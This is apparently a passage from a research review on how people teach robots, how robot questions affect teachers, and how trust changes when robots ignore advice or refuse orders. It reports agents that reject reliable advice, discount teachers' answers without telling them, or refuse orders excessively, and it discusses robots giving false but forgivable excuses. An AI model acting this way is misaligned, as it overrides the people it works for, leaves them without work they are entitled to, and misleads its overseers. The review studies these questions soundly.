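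In *active learning*, the learner chooses the examples it wants the teacher to judge. In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, 2010), 24 people taught a humanoid robot called Simon concepts such as "house", which meant a pink triangle above a square of any colour. Each teacher put two paper shapes on a table and told Simon whether they made a house.

The colour, shape and size of each of the two pieces may or may not matter, so after one example of a house, up to 2⁶ = 64 rules are possible. Simon looks for an example that splits the remaining rules as evenly as possible. If the top piece is a small pink triangle, it might ask the teacher to replace it with a small yellow triangle. Half of the rules require pink on top and half don't, so either answer eliminates 32. If every question halves the number of rules, six questions are enough to identify the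 right one.

A single wrong answer from the teacher could eliminate the correct rule, so Simon keeps the rules that fit the most answers. Later correct answers can then outweigh a mistake. Even a robot that only asks questions may therefore discount something its teacher said without telling the teacher.

### How much questioning people want

Each participant taught Simon in four sessions. In one, it asked no questions. In another, it asked one after every example the teacher labelled. In a third, it asked only when it had learned nothing from the teacher's last example or when few useful examples were left. In the fourth, it waited until the teacher said, "Do you have any questions?"

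When Simon asked no questions, only 6 of the 24 participants taught the concept exactly. Simon learned significantly better in the other three sessions, which didn't differ significantly from each other. People also rated it as more intelligent when it asked questions, and they enjoyed teaching it significantly more when they could invite questions than when it asked none. Practice may explain part of these differences, because the session without questions always came first.

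Constant questions made people feel less in control. On a scale from 1 (the teacher had complete control) to 7 (the robot, Simon, did), participants gave the session with a question after every example an average of 4.46, significantly higher than the other sessions. Some liked not having to think, but others felt bombarded or unimportant. When choosing between the two sessions with fewer questions, two thirds preferred the one in which they invited the questions.

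People may accept extra work if they can see that the questions help. In *Active Learning Improves the Teacher's Experience* (Reynaud, Ribeiro and Martins de Matos, 2022), 20 people taught a chat agent to recognise objects in pictures. The agent asked questions in one of two sessions. Teachers took 29% more turns when it asked, but they found the teaching about equally difficult, and 85% preferred the agent that asked. Only 25% felt that they alone controlled the dialogue when it asked, compared with 80% when it didn't, but most of the others described control as shared. The agent asked only when it was uncertain enough, so this result doesn't contradict the complaints about constant questions.

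A robot can also ask permission before it asks a question. In *Train your robot in AR* (Belardinelli, Wang and colleagues, 2025), people at the researchers' institute taught a holographic robot to prepare food in a virtual kitchen. After each demonstration, the robot asked whether it could ask a question. If the person agreed, it asked, for example, whether a microwave could also heat cola. The 33 people whose data the researchers analysed answered 463 questions in total.

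After the first session, the teachers' median trust score was 69%. The number of questions they had answered was not significantly related to their trust, engagement or sense of understanding the robot. The study may have missed an effect, though, because people who disliked the questions could decline them and no group taught a robot that asked none. People who felt they understood the robot better also trusted it more, but this correlation can't show which caused the other.

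### Why teachers ignore questions

Teachers sometimes don't recognise a robot's question. In an earlier pilot study reported in *Transparent Active Learning for Robots* (Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz, 2010), Simon asked without words by pointing at the piece to be replaced, looking towards a group of shapes and lighting up its ears in the colour it was asking for. Five of the seven people who saw these gestures misunderstood them, and red ears made some think Simon was angry. Simon's accuracy averaged 71% when taught by these five, 94% when taught by the two who understood the gestures, and 80% when taught by two others who saw no such gestures. The groups are far too small for a firm conclusion, but the misunderstood gestures may have been worse than none.

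A teacher who understands a robot's question may still not answer it. One of the two people who understood the gestures thought Simon's questions were inefficient because they changed only one piece at a time. He said he wanted to "disobey" but sometimes gave in out of "pity".

Some of Simon's requests taught it nothing. It could ask for only one piece to be replaced per request, so it sometimes needed two requests to reach a useful example, and the first was uninformative. In the larger experiment, Cakmak and colleagues told participants that they didn't have to do what Simon asked, and people often recognised these uninformative requests. When Simon chose when to ask, most of the questions that people declined were uninformative.

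Teachers answered the largest share of Simon's questions when it asked constantly, although the researchers had expected them to answer a larger share when it asked fewer. One possible reason is that a higher proportion of the questions were uninformative in the sessions with fewer questions. Another is that people who had begun by leading the lesson didn't want to give up control later. If so, a robot that obeys for several attempts and then starts to object, as the Darmstadt robot did, may meet more resistance than one that objects from the start.

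Some teachers responded to questions that the researchers counted as ignored. A question counted as answered only if the teacher labelled the requested example in the next turn. Several people instead set up the example and asked Simon to label it, and found that it could already do so correctly. Like some of the Darmstadt participants, they were checking whether the robot's input was worth following.

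### Which questions are easy to answer

Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, began by studying what people ask when learning. Twelve participants watched videos of simple tasks, such as stacking coloured circles like a sandwich, and asked an average of 41 questions each. Of these questions, 82% were about a feature of the task, such as whether the top circle had to be green. Another 14% asked the experimenter to judge an action, and 4% asked for a demonstration.

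Another 18 people then taught Simon three kitchen skills and answered two questions of each type.

| | Judge a movement | Give a demonstration | Explain a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Example** | "Can I pour cereal like this?" | "Can you show me how to add salt from here?" | "Can I pour at different heights?" |
| **People who ranked it smartest** | 3 | 2 | 13 |
| **People who ranked it easiest** | 10 | 3 | 5 |
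| **Average time to answer** | 3.3 s | 24.1 s | 7.2 s |

The ranking for smartness was statistically significant, but the one for ease was not (p = 0.21). Each question type was paired with only one skill, so some of the difference may come from the skills. The feature questions took longer to answer mainly because a few people didn't understand them at first. Without those cases, the average was 4.1 seconds.

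Most people answered the questions about movements and features with a plain yes or no, which was quick but sometimes misleading. One participant said yes to Simon and explained only in the questionnaire that the answer applied to a full box of cereal. In the virtual kitchen, the robot asked only whether a microwave could heat an egg, and a participant noted that it can but that they wouldn't recommend it. A robot that stores such answers without their conditions might later challenge good advice that seems to contradict them.

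### Difficult questions and poor answers

The questions that would teach a robot most may be hard for a person to answer. In *Teacher-Aware Active Robot Learning* (2019), Racca, Oulasvirta and Kyrki compared three ways of choosing questions in an experiment with 26 people and a small humanoid robot. In the first, the robot asked about whatever it was most uncertain about. In the second, it tried to reduce the teacher's effort by considering how each question followed from the last. The third combined the two and was a good compromise between learning and workload. Racca's dissertation, *Teacher-Learner Interaction for Robot Active Learning* (2020), reports that the choice of strategy affected teachers' workload, error rates and response times.

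LUNAA, the Darmstadt algorithm that scores each piece of advice, treats a slow answer as a sign that the teacher is unsure. But a teacher may also be slow because the robot has just changed the subject. The robot would then rate the teacher as less reliable because of its own poorly chosen question.

Some robots give less weight to poor answers. *How Much Should a Robot Trust the User Feedback?* describes a social robot that learned to recognise body poses by asking questions. People sometimes gave simplistic answers, which made the robot learn less well. In experiments with 24 users, the robot kept the benefits of asking when it relied less on their answers. But unless the robot tells people that their answers are too simple, they have no reason to give better ones.

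### When an agent ignores advice

*The Human Experience in Interactive Machine Learning* (Feigh and Krening, 2018) reports two experiments on how an agent's response to instructions affects its teacher. Both used a simple computer game in which the agent had to rescue an injured person while avoiding radiation.

In the first experiment, 24 people trained one agent with action advice and another with evaluative feedback. They found the agent that took advice less frustrating (p = 0.005), more intelligent and easier to understand. They gave both agents a similar number of inputs, so effort probably doesn't explain the difference. One participant felt "powerless" with the feedback agent because they couldn't stop it from jumping into a radioactive pit.

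The agents in this comparison received different kinds of input, and the one that took advice also performed better, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of following instructions. The kind of input may matter by itself. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, ten people who gave action advice rated the agent as better at following their input than did ten people who gave evaluative feedback.

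The second experiment was a better test because all 24 participants gave action advice to four versions of a Q-learning agent. The first version followed each instruction for five steps, and the second followed it for one. The third waited two seconds before following it for five steps, and the fourth followed advice only some of the time. People found the first version least frustrating and the third most frustrating, even though the third always obeyed. Even a short delay was very unwelcome in a game where the teacher can see everything and usually knows the best route.

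In *Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents on Human Satisfaction*, Srivastava, Frazier and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison in mazes that teachers could only partly see. In one study, 24 people guided the agents through a maze without hazards, and in another, 30 people guided them through a maze where touching water ended the attempt. This time, people were much more tolerant of the delay, and in the maze with water the delayed agent was the least frustrating. The researchers suggest that a short delay gives teachers time to decide what to do next. But the delayed agent now moved only one step per instruction, which may also have made it easier to control.

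In both mazes, people gave the lowest ratings to the agent that followed advice 60% of the time. It ranked last on every measure, including intelligence, performance and how well people understood it. An agent with that rate has about an 8% chance (0.6⁵) of following five instructions in a row. When participants explained what had frustrated them, 67% in the first group and 50% in the second mentioned whether the agents followed their advice. This was the most common reason in both groups, although response speed came close in the second, at 47%.

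People kept giving advice when they were ignored, at least within one session. In the maze without water, participants gave less advice to agents they met later in the experiment, but their advice to the unreliable agent didn't decline in this way. Srivastava and colleagues interpret this as continued engagement, but people may have just been repeating themselves, so a teacher's persistence is poor evidence of satisfaction.

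These results raise a concern about robots such as LUNAA, which rejects advice with a probability at least equal to its self-confidence, β. Once β reaches 0.4, LUNAA rejects even perfectly reliable advice 40% of the time, as often as the worst agent in the mazes. Its teacher might notice fewer of these rejections, since a robot that has learned well will often choose the advised action anyway.

The maze agent also ignored advice at random, whether good or bad, so it took more steps to finish. A robot that ignored only bad advice would do better at the task, and its teacher might forgive it more easily. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people dislike unpredictable disobedience, but they don't show how people react when the robot has a good reason to disobey.

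### An agent that visibly follows advice

The version that followed advice for five steps used an approach called *Newtonian Action Advice*, which Krening and Feigh designed to be predictable. It treats advice as a push. If the teacher says "right", the agent immediately moves right and continues for a fixed number of steps, until "friction" ends the effect and it goes back to choosing for itself. The number of steps is

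steps = desired duration in seconds × steps per second

An agent that takes two steps per second and should follow advice for four seconds would follow it for eight steps. The teacher can interrupt the agent with a new instruction at any time.

The agent also remembers the advice for every situation it passes through during those steps, and repeats the advised action if it returns to one of them. If the teacher later gives different advice, the new advice replaces the old. LUNAA's consistency rule, by contrast, counts earlier mistakes against a later correction. The agent uses reinforcement learning to choose actions only where it has no advice.

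The design lets people teach a route that the reward doesn't favour. In a simulation, an agent given two instructions took the shortest path, right beside the radiation, and earned a reward of 102. When given four instructions, it took a safer path that was two steps longer and earned 100. An agent that judged advice only by reward would have treated the detour as a mistake. Krening and Feigh warn that teachers can feel ignored when an agent follows advice at first and later maximises reward, and a rising β could have the same effect.

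But Newtonian Action Advice has no defence against bad advice. In another simulation, the agent repeatedly walked into walls because it applied an instruction for too many steps, and the simulated teacher rarely corrected it. Krening and Feigh expect a person to step in quickly. That expectation is reasonable when the mistake is as obvious as walking into a wall, but not in the sorting task, where the teacher can't foresee a mistake.

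### From questions to challenges

The experiments with Simon suggest that teachers judge whether a robot's messages are worth answering. If a robot makes several poor challenges early on, its teacher may therefore be unwilling to consider a good one later. This is a reason for the robot to wait until it has solid evidence before challenging its teacher.

Teachers' preference for inviting questions is harder to apply to objections. A question can usually wait, but a robot that objects only when asked would stay silent whenever the teacher hadn't noticed a problem. As a compromise, the robot could signal that it has an objection and let the teacher decide when to hear it, but the signal would need to be clearer than coloured ears.

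A challenge also delays the action, but the maze results suggest that people may mind a delay less when they can't see all the information they need. The sorting task fits that description better than a task in which the teacher is sure of the answer. Unlike a challenge, though, the maze agent's delay didn't imply that the teacher was wrong, so people might still resent a challenge that takes just as long.

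For the same reason, the fact that people like a robot's questions is weak evidence that they will like its challenges. A challenge may suggest that the teacher lacks the useful knowledge a question implies they have.

A robot could phrase its objection as a question, such as "Does colour matter?", which might lead a teacher to reconsider without being told they are wrong. But many people in the sorting task believed that colour did matter and would probably have said yes. The robot would then have a second wrong answer and would still have to decide whether to object.

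## What moves people's trust in a robot they are teaching?

When a robot learns, forgets and improves without disputing its teacher, people's trust mostly follows the successes and failures they can see. Teaching the robot themselves also seems to help them keep trusting it after early mistakes, though fewer studies have tested this. We need this baseline to judge what a challenge does to trust.

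### When the robot fails, teachers doubt themselves too

Hedlund, Johnson and Gombolay (2021) had people without robotics expertise teach a robot arm to pick and place an object, insert a rod and retrieve an object. Each person either moved the arm by hand, steered it with a joystick, or wore a glove that a camera tracked. After practising, they gave a single demonstration, and the robot then succeeded or failed. As Gietl (2025) explains in *Learning from Demonstrations*, the researchers had already recorded the robot's movements and decided which attempts would fail. The participants believed that the robot had learned from their demonstration.

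When the robot failed, people trusted both it and themselves less, and they found the work more demanding. The quality of their demonstrations had no influence on the outcome, so bad teaching can't explain the drop in trust, and people doubted themselves over a failure they hadn't caused.

People who trust themselves less might blame themselves for a poor demonstration, or they might only think that they and this robot don't work well together. The teaching method also made a difference, with people who moved the arm by hand having a lower impression of themselves than those who used the joystick or the glove.

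This matters for a robot that obeys first and objects later, as the one in Darmstadt did. A teacher who sorted by colour would have seen it choose the wrong box about half the time. The teacher's rule caused those failures, but they probably lowered trust in the robot too, and may have done so before it first objected.

### What forgetting does to trust

In *Human Perceptions of Task Load and Trust*, Ayub, De Francesco and colleagues had 40 students aged 18 to 37 each teach a mobile robot over five sessions. The students showed the robot household objects and named them, then asked it to find an object on a table. The robot pointed to the one it had recognised.

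Half of the students taught a robot that retrained its image recognition only on the objects from the latest session, so it lost much of what it had learned before. The others taught a robot that grouped similar images of each object, stored the average of each group, and identified new images by comparing them with the nearest averages. It could add new objects without replacing the old ones. After each session, the students rated six statements about trust from 1 to 5.

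| | Forgetful robot | Robot that remembered |
|---|---|---|
| **Objects found at first** | About 50% | About 50% |
| **Objects found in later sessions** | About 27% | About 50% |
| **Average trust over all sessions** | 1.87 | 2.83 |
| **Trust after the first session** | Fell significantly | No significant change |
| **Workload (0 to 100)** | 28.1 | 26.4 |

The gap between the two averages overstates the effect of forgetting. Trust already differed significantly in the first session, when the robots were about equally accurate and the forgetful one had no earlier lessons to forget. Chance differences between two groups of 20 could explain that early gap. The fall in trust within the forgetful robot's group is better evidence, although a robot that became less accurate for some other reason might have lost just as much trust.

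The other robot stayed at about 50% accuracy, and people's trust in it stayed just below the middle of the scale even after five sessions of teaching.

Teachers could similarly lose trust in a robot that challenges them, because a challenge can look like forgetting. If a teacher has said ten times that heavy objects go on the left and the robot now proposes the right, the teacher may think it has forgotten the earlier lessons. The Darmstadt robot's message didn't mention any earlier advice. A message such as "You have told me left ten times, and it failed each time" would show that the robot remembers. None of these studies tested whether such a message would protect trust.

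### Slow progress and a bad first impression

A robot that improves slowly can still lose its teacher's goodwill. In Gietl's own experiment, 24 people each taught four humanoid robots in virtual reality to place three cubes in the right order. The robots differed in how skilled they seemed at the start and how fast they learned.

Each robot first drew a rectangle, either perfectly or with obvious errors, to show its initial skill. The learning that followed was simulated. Every correct demonstration added 11 percentage points to a slow learner's proficiency and 34 to a fast learner's, and this proficiency determined which mistakes the robot made.

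| Correct demonstrations so far | Slow learner | Fast learner |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Wrong order, cubes misplaced | Wrong order |
| **2** | Wrong order, cubes misplaced | Cubes misplaced |
| **3** | Wrong order, cubes misplaced | No mistakes |
| **4 to 6** | Wrong order | No mistakes |
| **7 to 9** | Cubes misplaced | No mistakes |
| **10** | No mistakes | No mistakes |

The teacher of a slow learner could therefore give nine correct demonstrations and see the robot fail every time. Through the first three, the robot kept making the same kind of mistake, although its proficiency had risen to 33%. From the fourth demonstration on, participants could stop at any time. They gave slow learners an average of 7.8 demonstrations, which brought them to an average proficiency of 79%, while every fast learner reached 100%.

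People found the fast learners more humanlike, lively, likeable and intelligent than the slow ones. Average likeability was 3.35 out of 5 for the fast learners and 2.91 for the slow ones. Initial skill had little effect by itself. But the robot that drew badly and then learned slowly scored only 1.75 for humanlikeness, while the other three scored between 2.29 and 2.47. A bad first impression may therefore matter mostly when the robot is slow to improve. However, of the two robots that drew badly, the slow learner left its rectangle open and the fast learner drew something like an hourglass, so the drawings themselves may have contributed.

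Gietl recommends that designers prioritize fast-learning algorithms, but people's motivation and confidence in their own teaching were related to whether the robot eventually succeeded, regardless of how fast it learned. Gietl added this analysis afterwards, and it has two possible explanations. The robot's success may have made people more confident, or confident people may have kept teaching until the slow robot succeeded.

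Gietl did not measure trust. *RoboTeach* (Kassem, Gietl and colleagues, 2025) examines the same two factors in a similar task and probably uses the same experiment, so the two works shouldn't count as independent evidence.

### Does it help to see the robot learning?

People might trust a robot more if they have watched it learn, because they would feel that they understand it. This is close to Koert and colleagues' explanation of why people resist challenges. In *Towards Cognitive Robots That People Accept in Their Home*, Moorman, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay (2022) planned to test the idea by showing people a care robot that cuts a banana and adds the right medicine to the plate.

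In one version, the robot downloaded the skill from the cloud, so there was no learning to watch. In the others, it learned by trial and error, alone, with a person's good and bad ratings, or with a person's demonstrations. The robot reached the same final performance in all four versions. In the planned higher-risk tests that followed, a sharp metal knife would replace the plastic one, and medicines labelled as morphine, aspirin and antibiotics would replace the vitamins. The robot would succeed in about 80% of these tests. Participants could press a stop button if they expected it to fail or felt unsafe. Their use of the button would show how far they relied on the robot, in addition to what they said about it.

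Moorman, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues expected people to trust a robot more if they had seen it learn, and most of all if it had learned from demonstrations. Their results, in *Impacts of Robot Learning on User Attitude and Behavior*, gave little support for this. The more a person was involved in the robot's learning, the less humanlike the robot seemed. According to Gietl's summary, the robot's perceived success affected how reliable people found it, but the way it learned did not. Tarakli and Di Nuovo (2023), in *User Perception of Teachable Robots*, likewise say that perceived success influences trust more than the teaching method does.

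This is evidence against the idea that seeing a robot learn is enough to build trust. It is weaker evidence about explanations, since a video of trial and error doesn't show people what the robot has learned or why it makes a particular choice. The link between perceived success and trust is also uncertain. If people saw the same level of performance, their ratings of success differed partly because they judged it differently, and someone who already trusts robots may judge a doubtful attempt more generously.

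People who met the robot in person rated it more favourably than those who took part remotely, although the researchers had expected people to trust it less when it was in the same room with a knife. The presence of a researcher may have reassured the in-person participants. Care partners, who support people at home, thought the robot was less successful with the medicine than the general public did. Someone who knows the harm a wrong pill can do may therefore trust a robot less even before it objects to anything.

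Tarakli and Di Nuovo ran a similar comparison online with 138 people aged 18 to 26, chosen as a substitute for schoolchildren. The participants watched a small robot learn to cross a maze, move a cube or sort objects. One group saw an experimenter teach it by rating its actions, another saw the experimenter choose between pairs of its movements, and a third saw the robot download the skill. In the tests that followed, every group saw two successes, one failure and one attempt that succeeded in a roundabout way.

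People who saw the experimenter rate the robot's actions found the robot more responsive, while choosing between movements gave results similar to downloading. The teaching method's overall effect was only just significant (p = 0.048), and the study had no trust scale. Its participants also had no teaching of their own to be proud of or doubt, so it can't show how teaching a robot affects the teacher.

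### Taking part in the teaching

Chi and Malle (2024), in *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners*, tested the effect of involvement by randomly assigning people either to teach a virtual robot interactively or to supervise it as it learned to behave appropriately in a healthcare setting. The researchers controlled the robot's improvement over 15 rounds, from many mistakes to almost none. Participants reported their trust as training went on.

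The interactive teachers lost less trust than the supervisors did when the robot made its early mistakes. They also became more willing to trust it with additional tasks and took more credit for its improvement. This held even when the robot learned slowly. Because participants were randomly assigned to teach or supervise and the researchers controlled the robot's performance, this is the best evidence that teaching itself affects trust.

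Chi and Malle's finding can be reconciled with Ayub and colleagues' results. Chi and Malle's robot always improved in the end, while neither of the robots that Ayub and colleagues' students taught became more accurate over the five sessions. Teaching a robot may therefore make people more patient with a poor start, but they may still need to see progress. However, Chi and Malle used a virtual robot and social norms, while Ayub and colleagues used a physical robot and household objects, so only an experiment that varied both involvement and progress could confirm this explanation.

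The teachers' sense of credit may partly explain their trust, since people often value what they helped to make. Giving instructions may also have kept them more attentive, so that they noticed progress the supervisors missed.

Tarakli (2026), a doctoral thesis on robots that children can teach, treats trust in the robot and ownership, the feeling that the robot is partly one's own work, as separate outcomes of involvement in teaching. An objection from the robot could affect the two in opposite ways. A proud teacher might see it as proof that the lessons worked, or as a rejection of them. In the thesis, primary school pupils also taught a robot by judging its actions. They engaged more with the robot than with practising alone, and some remembered more of the material. This engagement doesn't tell us whether a child would follow the robot's advice, and nearly all the teachers whose trust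 researchers have measured here were adults.

Teachers seem to connect the robot's performance with their own. Participants in Hedlund and colleagues' study doubted themselves after the robot failed, and participants in Chi and Malle's took credit when it improved, although the researchers had arranged both results. A robot therefore can't assume that its teacher knows who was responsible for the last result.

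Trust also affects how people teach. In *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies*, Chi and Malle (2023) report that people switch between telling a robot what to do and evaluating what it did, depending on its recent performance, its overall progress and how their trust in it is changing. A teacher whose trust changes may therefore give the robot more or fewer instructions to challenge, which makes it hard to compare acceptance of its challenges early in training with acceptance later.

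### What this implies for the timing of a challenge

None of these robots disputed its teacher's advice, so any conclusion about when a robot should do so is an inference. A teacher probably trusts a robot that has just failed less than one that has just succeeded. But if the failure has also made the teacher less sure of themselves, they may be as ready as before to accept an objection.

A simple calculation shows why. Say there are two boxes, and the robot and the teacher disagree about which is right. The teacher expects the robot to be right with probability u and themselves with probability v. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that the robot is right this time is

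u(1 − v) / [ u(1 − v) + v(1 − u) ]

because exactly one of them must be right. The numbers below are invented, but they show how much depends on whom the teacher doubts after a failure.

| | Robot right (u) | Teacher right (v) | Robot right in this disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the failure** | 0.8 | 0.7 | 63% |
| **Teacher doubts only the robot** | 0.6 | 0.7 | 39% |
| **Teacher doubts both** | 0.6 | 0.5 | 60% |

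After the failure, trust in the robot falls by the same amount in both cases, but a teacher who compares these chances would reject the robot's challenge in one case and accept it in the other. A questionnaire that measures only trust in the robot would not show this difference.

The cause of the failure should therefore matter. If the robot followed an order to use the left box and failed, the teacher has a reason to doubt the order. The next time the teacher gives that order, the robot can refer to the failure they saw. If the robot failed while trying its own idea, the teacher has more reason to doubt the robot. So a random exploratory move would be especially badly timed just before the robot challenges an order.

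*Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026) distinguishes slips, mistakes and lapses. In the sorting task, fumbling an object would be a slip, choosing the wrong box a mistake, and forgetting a step a lapse. A slip is no evidence of whether the robot has the right box in mind, so it shouldn't affect how the teacher responds to the robot's next challenge, but it may still make them less willing to listen. The study had 326 people watch videos of a robot arm trying to put a bottle in a trash can. It was designed to test whether the three kinds of failure affect perceived reliability differently, and whether the effect of a later success depends on the failure before it. However, the participants were observers, and the robot gave them no advice to accept or reject.

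Waiting for a success before questioning the teacher is also risky. A robot that has just sorted three heavy objects correctly may have earned its teacher's trust without knowing anything about light ones. If it then questions the teacher's advice about a light object, the teacher may accept a guess. The robot's evidence about that particular choice is a better reason to speak up than its latest result. When the gripper is already over the wrong box, the robot also has no time to wait for a success.

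## What happens to trust when a robot or AI agent refuses or disagrees?

Most of the research on this question deals with robots that are teammates or assistants, not students. The people in these experiments haven't taught the robot anything, so they have no lessons to defend. Many of the robots also refuse outright, which probably reduces trust more than challenging an instruction would.

### A teammate that won't come straight away

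In Webb, Huang and colleagues' *When Robots Say No*, 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate. They could put out half of the fires alone but needed the robot's help with the rest. Between these joint tasks, the robot searched the building on its own, sometimes out of sight.

Halfway through the game, the robot didn't come when the player needed it. Nineteen players received the message "I'm busy." The other 19 received a message saying that it couldn't come right then and giving the reason, "I need to go help someone evacuate the building first." In both versions, the robot was helping someone the player couldn't see, and it came back after 30 seconds. Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 at nine points in the game.

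| Average trust | "I'm busy" | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Before the refusal** | 8.11 | 7.95 |
| **Just after it** | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| **End of the game** | 6.21 | 7.89 |

The explanation didn't prevent the drop, but it helped trust recover. By the end, players who received the explanation had regained 98% of the trust they lost, compared with 51% for the others. The difference between the final ratings was statistically significant (p = 0.026). Webb and colleagues suggest that people first react emotionally to a refusal and only later judge the reason for it. The robot's return, which its message had implied, may also have helped.

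But the two messages differed in more than the reason. "I'm busy" is curt and doesn't suggest that help will come later, so some of the benefit may have come from politeness or from the implied promise to return. A third group that read "I can't come right now, but I'll be there soon" would have helped separate these effects.

A longer trust questionnaire, which players completed before and after the game, showed a much smaller difference. The average score fell from 70.59 to 64.24 without the explanation and from 72.20 to 66.41 with it. Only the first fall was statistically significant (p = 0.047 and p = 0.090), but the two falls were so similar in size that this is weak evidence of a difference between the groups. On individual questions, players who received the explanation rated the robot higher after the game for integrity and for acting as part of the team, while the others rated it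 lower.

People with more negative attitudes towards robots also trusted this one less after the game (r = −0.38), but not before it. A refusal may bring out a dislike that doesn't affect trust while the robot is cooperating.

The game included only one refusal, whereas a learning robot might object many times. Webb and colleagues describe an experiment by Esterwood and Robert in which a robot repeatedly let people down. Apologies, denials, promises and explanations all failed to fully restore trust, though trust may have had too little time to recover between failures. Players in the firefighting game also had to use the robot for some fires, so their ratings don't show whether they would have relied on it by choice.

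### When people can see that an order is dangerous

People can also trust a robot far more when it refuses an order than when it obeys. Kuzmenko and Shvai found this in a different paper with the same main title, *When Robots Say No*, which introduces a test environment called the Empathic Ethical Disobedience Gym. They asked 54 people, mostly aged 18 to 24 and living in Ukraine, to read ten scenarios in which someone gave a robot a clearly risky order, such as a supervisor telling it to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity.

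For each scenario, participants read one of three responses, chosen at random. The robot either obeyed, refused out of concern for people ("I'm worried this is unsafe"), or refused and offered an alternative ("I can bring a dolly to move it"). On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust was 2.84 when the robot obeyed, 6.11 when it expressed concern, and 6.20 when it offered an alternative.

The results may differ from those of the firefighting game because these readers could see that the order was unsafe. The players couldn't see the person who needed to leave the building, so at first they knew only that the robot wasn't helping them. This explanation is an inference, since neither study varied how much people could see. The studies also differ in that the players needed the robot's help, while the readers had nothing at stake.

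The players' ratings show how far trust fell from its earlier level, but the readers gave no rating before the robot responded. Their answers therefore show only that they preferred a refusal to dangerous obedience. They might still have trusted the robot less than if nobody had given it a risky order.

A teacher in the sorting task is more like the firefighting player, because they can't feel the weight that makes their advice wrong. So the robot's objection may lower their trust at first, even if the robot gives a good reason. The results from the written scenarios apply better to a robot that objects when its teacher is about to drop a glass.

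Every refusal in the scenarios was justified and came with a reason or an alternative. They therefore can't show how people react to an unexplained refusal, or to a well-explained refusal of a harmless order. This becomes a problem in Kuzmenko and Shvai's simulation, which uses the ratings to predict how trust changes. In simplified form, the rule is

new trust = (1 − k) · old trust + a · safe outcome − b · accident + c · explained refusal

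Here k is the rate at which trust fades. Each of the last three terms counts only if its event happened, and a, b and c are the effects of those events on trust.

Under this rule, an explained refusal raises trust whether or not the order was risky. Suppose k is 0.1, c is 0.08, and nothing else affects trust. If the robot refuses every order with an explanation, trust settles at 0.08 / 0.1 = 0.8 out of 1, although a real person would surely lose patience with a robot that never does anything useful.

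One agent trained in the simulation refused 19.2 orders per episode and reached an average trust of 0.98, although only 78% of its refusals were justified. A simple rule based on estimated risk refused 10.6 orders per episode, and 91% of its refusals were justified, but its average trust was only 0.26. The trained agent also caused far fewer accidents, which explains part of the difference. These trust scores are predictions from a formula, so they shouldn't count as evidence that people will tolerate frequent objections.

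### Whether the robot couldn't obey or chose not to

People seem to forgive a robot more easily if it didn't choose to let them down. Bai and Chen (2024), in *Effects of Explanations by Robots on Trust Repair in Human-Robot Collaborations*, studied a robot that departed from a person's directions in a navigation task. The robot blamed outside circumstances, its lack of ability or its lack of integrity, or gave no explanation. According to Webb and colleagues' summary, blaming circumstances restored trust most effectively, and admitting a lack of integrity did so least effectively.

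*Trust violations due to error or choice* reports a similar result. Participants followed a partner who was supposed to warn them of danger, but they encountered a hazard anyway. When the partner then explained that it had failed to detect the threat, people's view of it recovered in every respect. When it explained that it had knowingly taken a risky route because it was the fastest, people again considered it capable, but their view of its goodwill and integrity didn't recover. The results were the same whether the partner was a robot or a virtual human.

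The firefighting robot had also made a choice, but people rated its integrity higher after it explained itself. This may be because it had left the player to help someone in danger, while the other partner had put the participant in danger to save time. If so, people can accept a deliberate refusal when they approve of the robot's goal.

This suggests a learning robot should base its objection on what happened in the task. "Heavy objects have failed in the left box six times" gives the teacher a reason that doesn't depend on the robot's preferences, while "I prefer the right box" sounds like the robot's choice. The robot could also say that it expects the teacher's goal to fail, which makes clear that they share that goal. None of these experiments tested such messages with a teacher.

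Designers could misuse these findings, because the explanation people forgive most easily isn't always the true one. If a robot takes a wrong turn by mistake and blames a blocked corridor, it may recover trust it doesn't deserve. The robot in the sorting task could also do this if it made a random exploratory move and claimed to be acting on evidence about weight.

A robot whose objection is correct has nothing to apologise for, even if the objection surprises its teacher. *Explanations and trust* (2023), which examines a search-and-rescue robot that departs from expected behaviour, makes the similar point that an apology may not suit unexpected behaviour, because that behaviour may not be an error. An apology could also make the teacher think the objection was a mistake.

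The mere ability to disobey can make robots seem threatening. Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, showed people in the United States a video of robots performing various tasks. They told one group that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and the other that the robots could only follow commands. The first group saw robots in general as a greater threat to jobs, resources and safety, and to what makes humans distinctive. They also had more negative attitudes towards robots and were more opposed to robotics research.

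These results concern attitudes towards robots in general, not trust in a particular robot. The description also combined autonomy with the ability to disregard commands, so we can't tell which people found threatening. But a robot that objects shows that it has its own estimate of what to do, which may make some teachers uncomfortable however good the estimate is. The Darmstadt participant who felt that the robot wanted to force its opinion on them may have reacted this way.

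People may also interpret the same objection differently depending on how they see the robot. In *A New Theory of Robot Conflict and Compromise*, Matthews, Cumings and colleagues propose that someone who sees the robot as an advanced tool will treat a disagreement as a technical matter and compromise if they trust its performance, while someone who sees it as a teammate with a mind of its own will treat the disagreement more personally. If this is right, a record of successful attempts should persuade the first person more than the second. This is a theory, and the experiments here didn't compare the two groups.

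### How strongly a robot should word its objection

An objection can damage a person's *face*, the self-image they want others to respect. Jackson, Williams and Smith (2020), in *Exploring the Role of Gender in Perceptions of Robotic Noncompliance*, tested how much of this damage people consider appropriate. They analysed answers from 118 people in the United States who watched videos of a small humanoid robot teaching two people to play Battleship. When one player left the room, the other asked the robot either to give a hint about how to win or to check the absent player's wallet for money.

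The robot refused with either a mild question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me to do that?") or a stronger rebuke ("You shouldn't ask me to do that. It's wrong!"). Every participant saw both responses to both requests and rated the robot's harshness from 1 (not harsh enough) to 7 (too harsh), with 4 meaning appropriate.

| | Request for a hint | Request to check the wallet |
|---|---|---|
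| **Question** | About right | Not harsh enough |
| **Rebuke** | Too harsh | About right |

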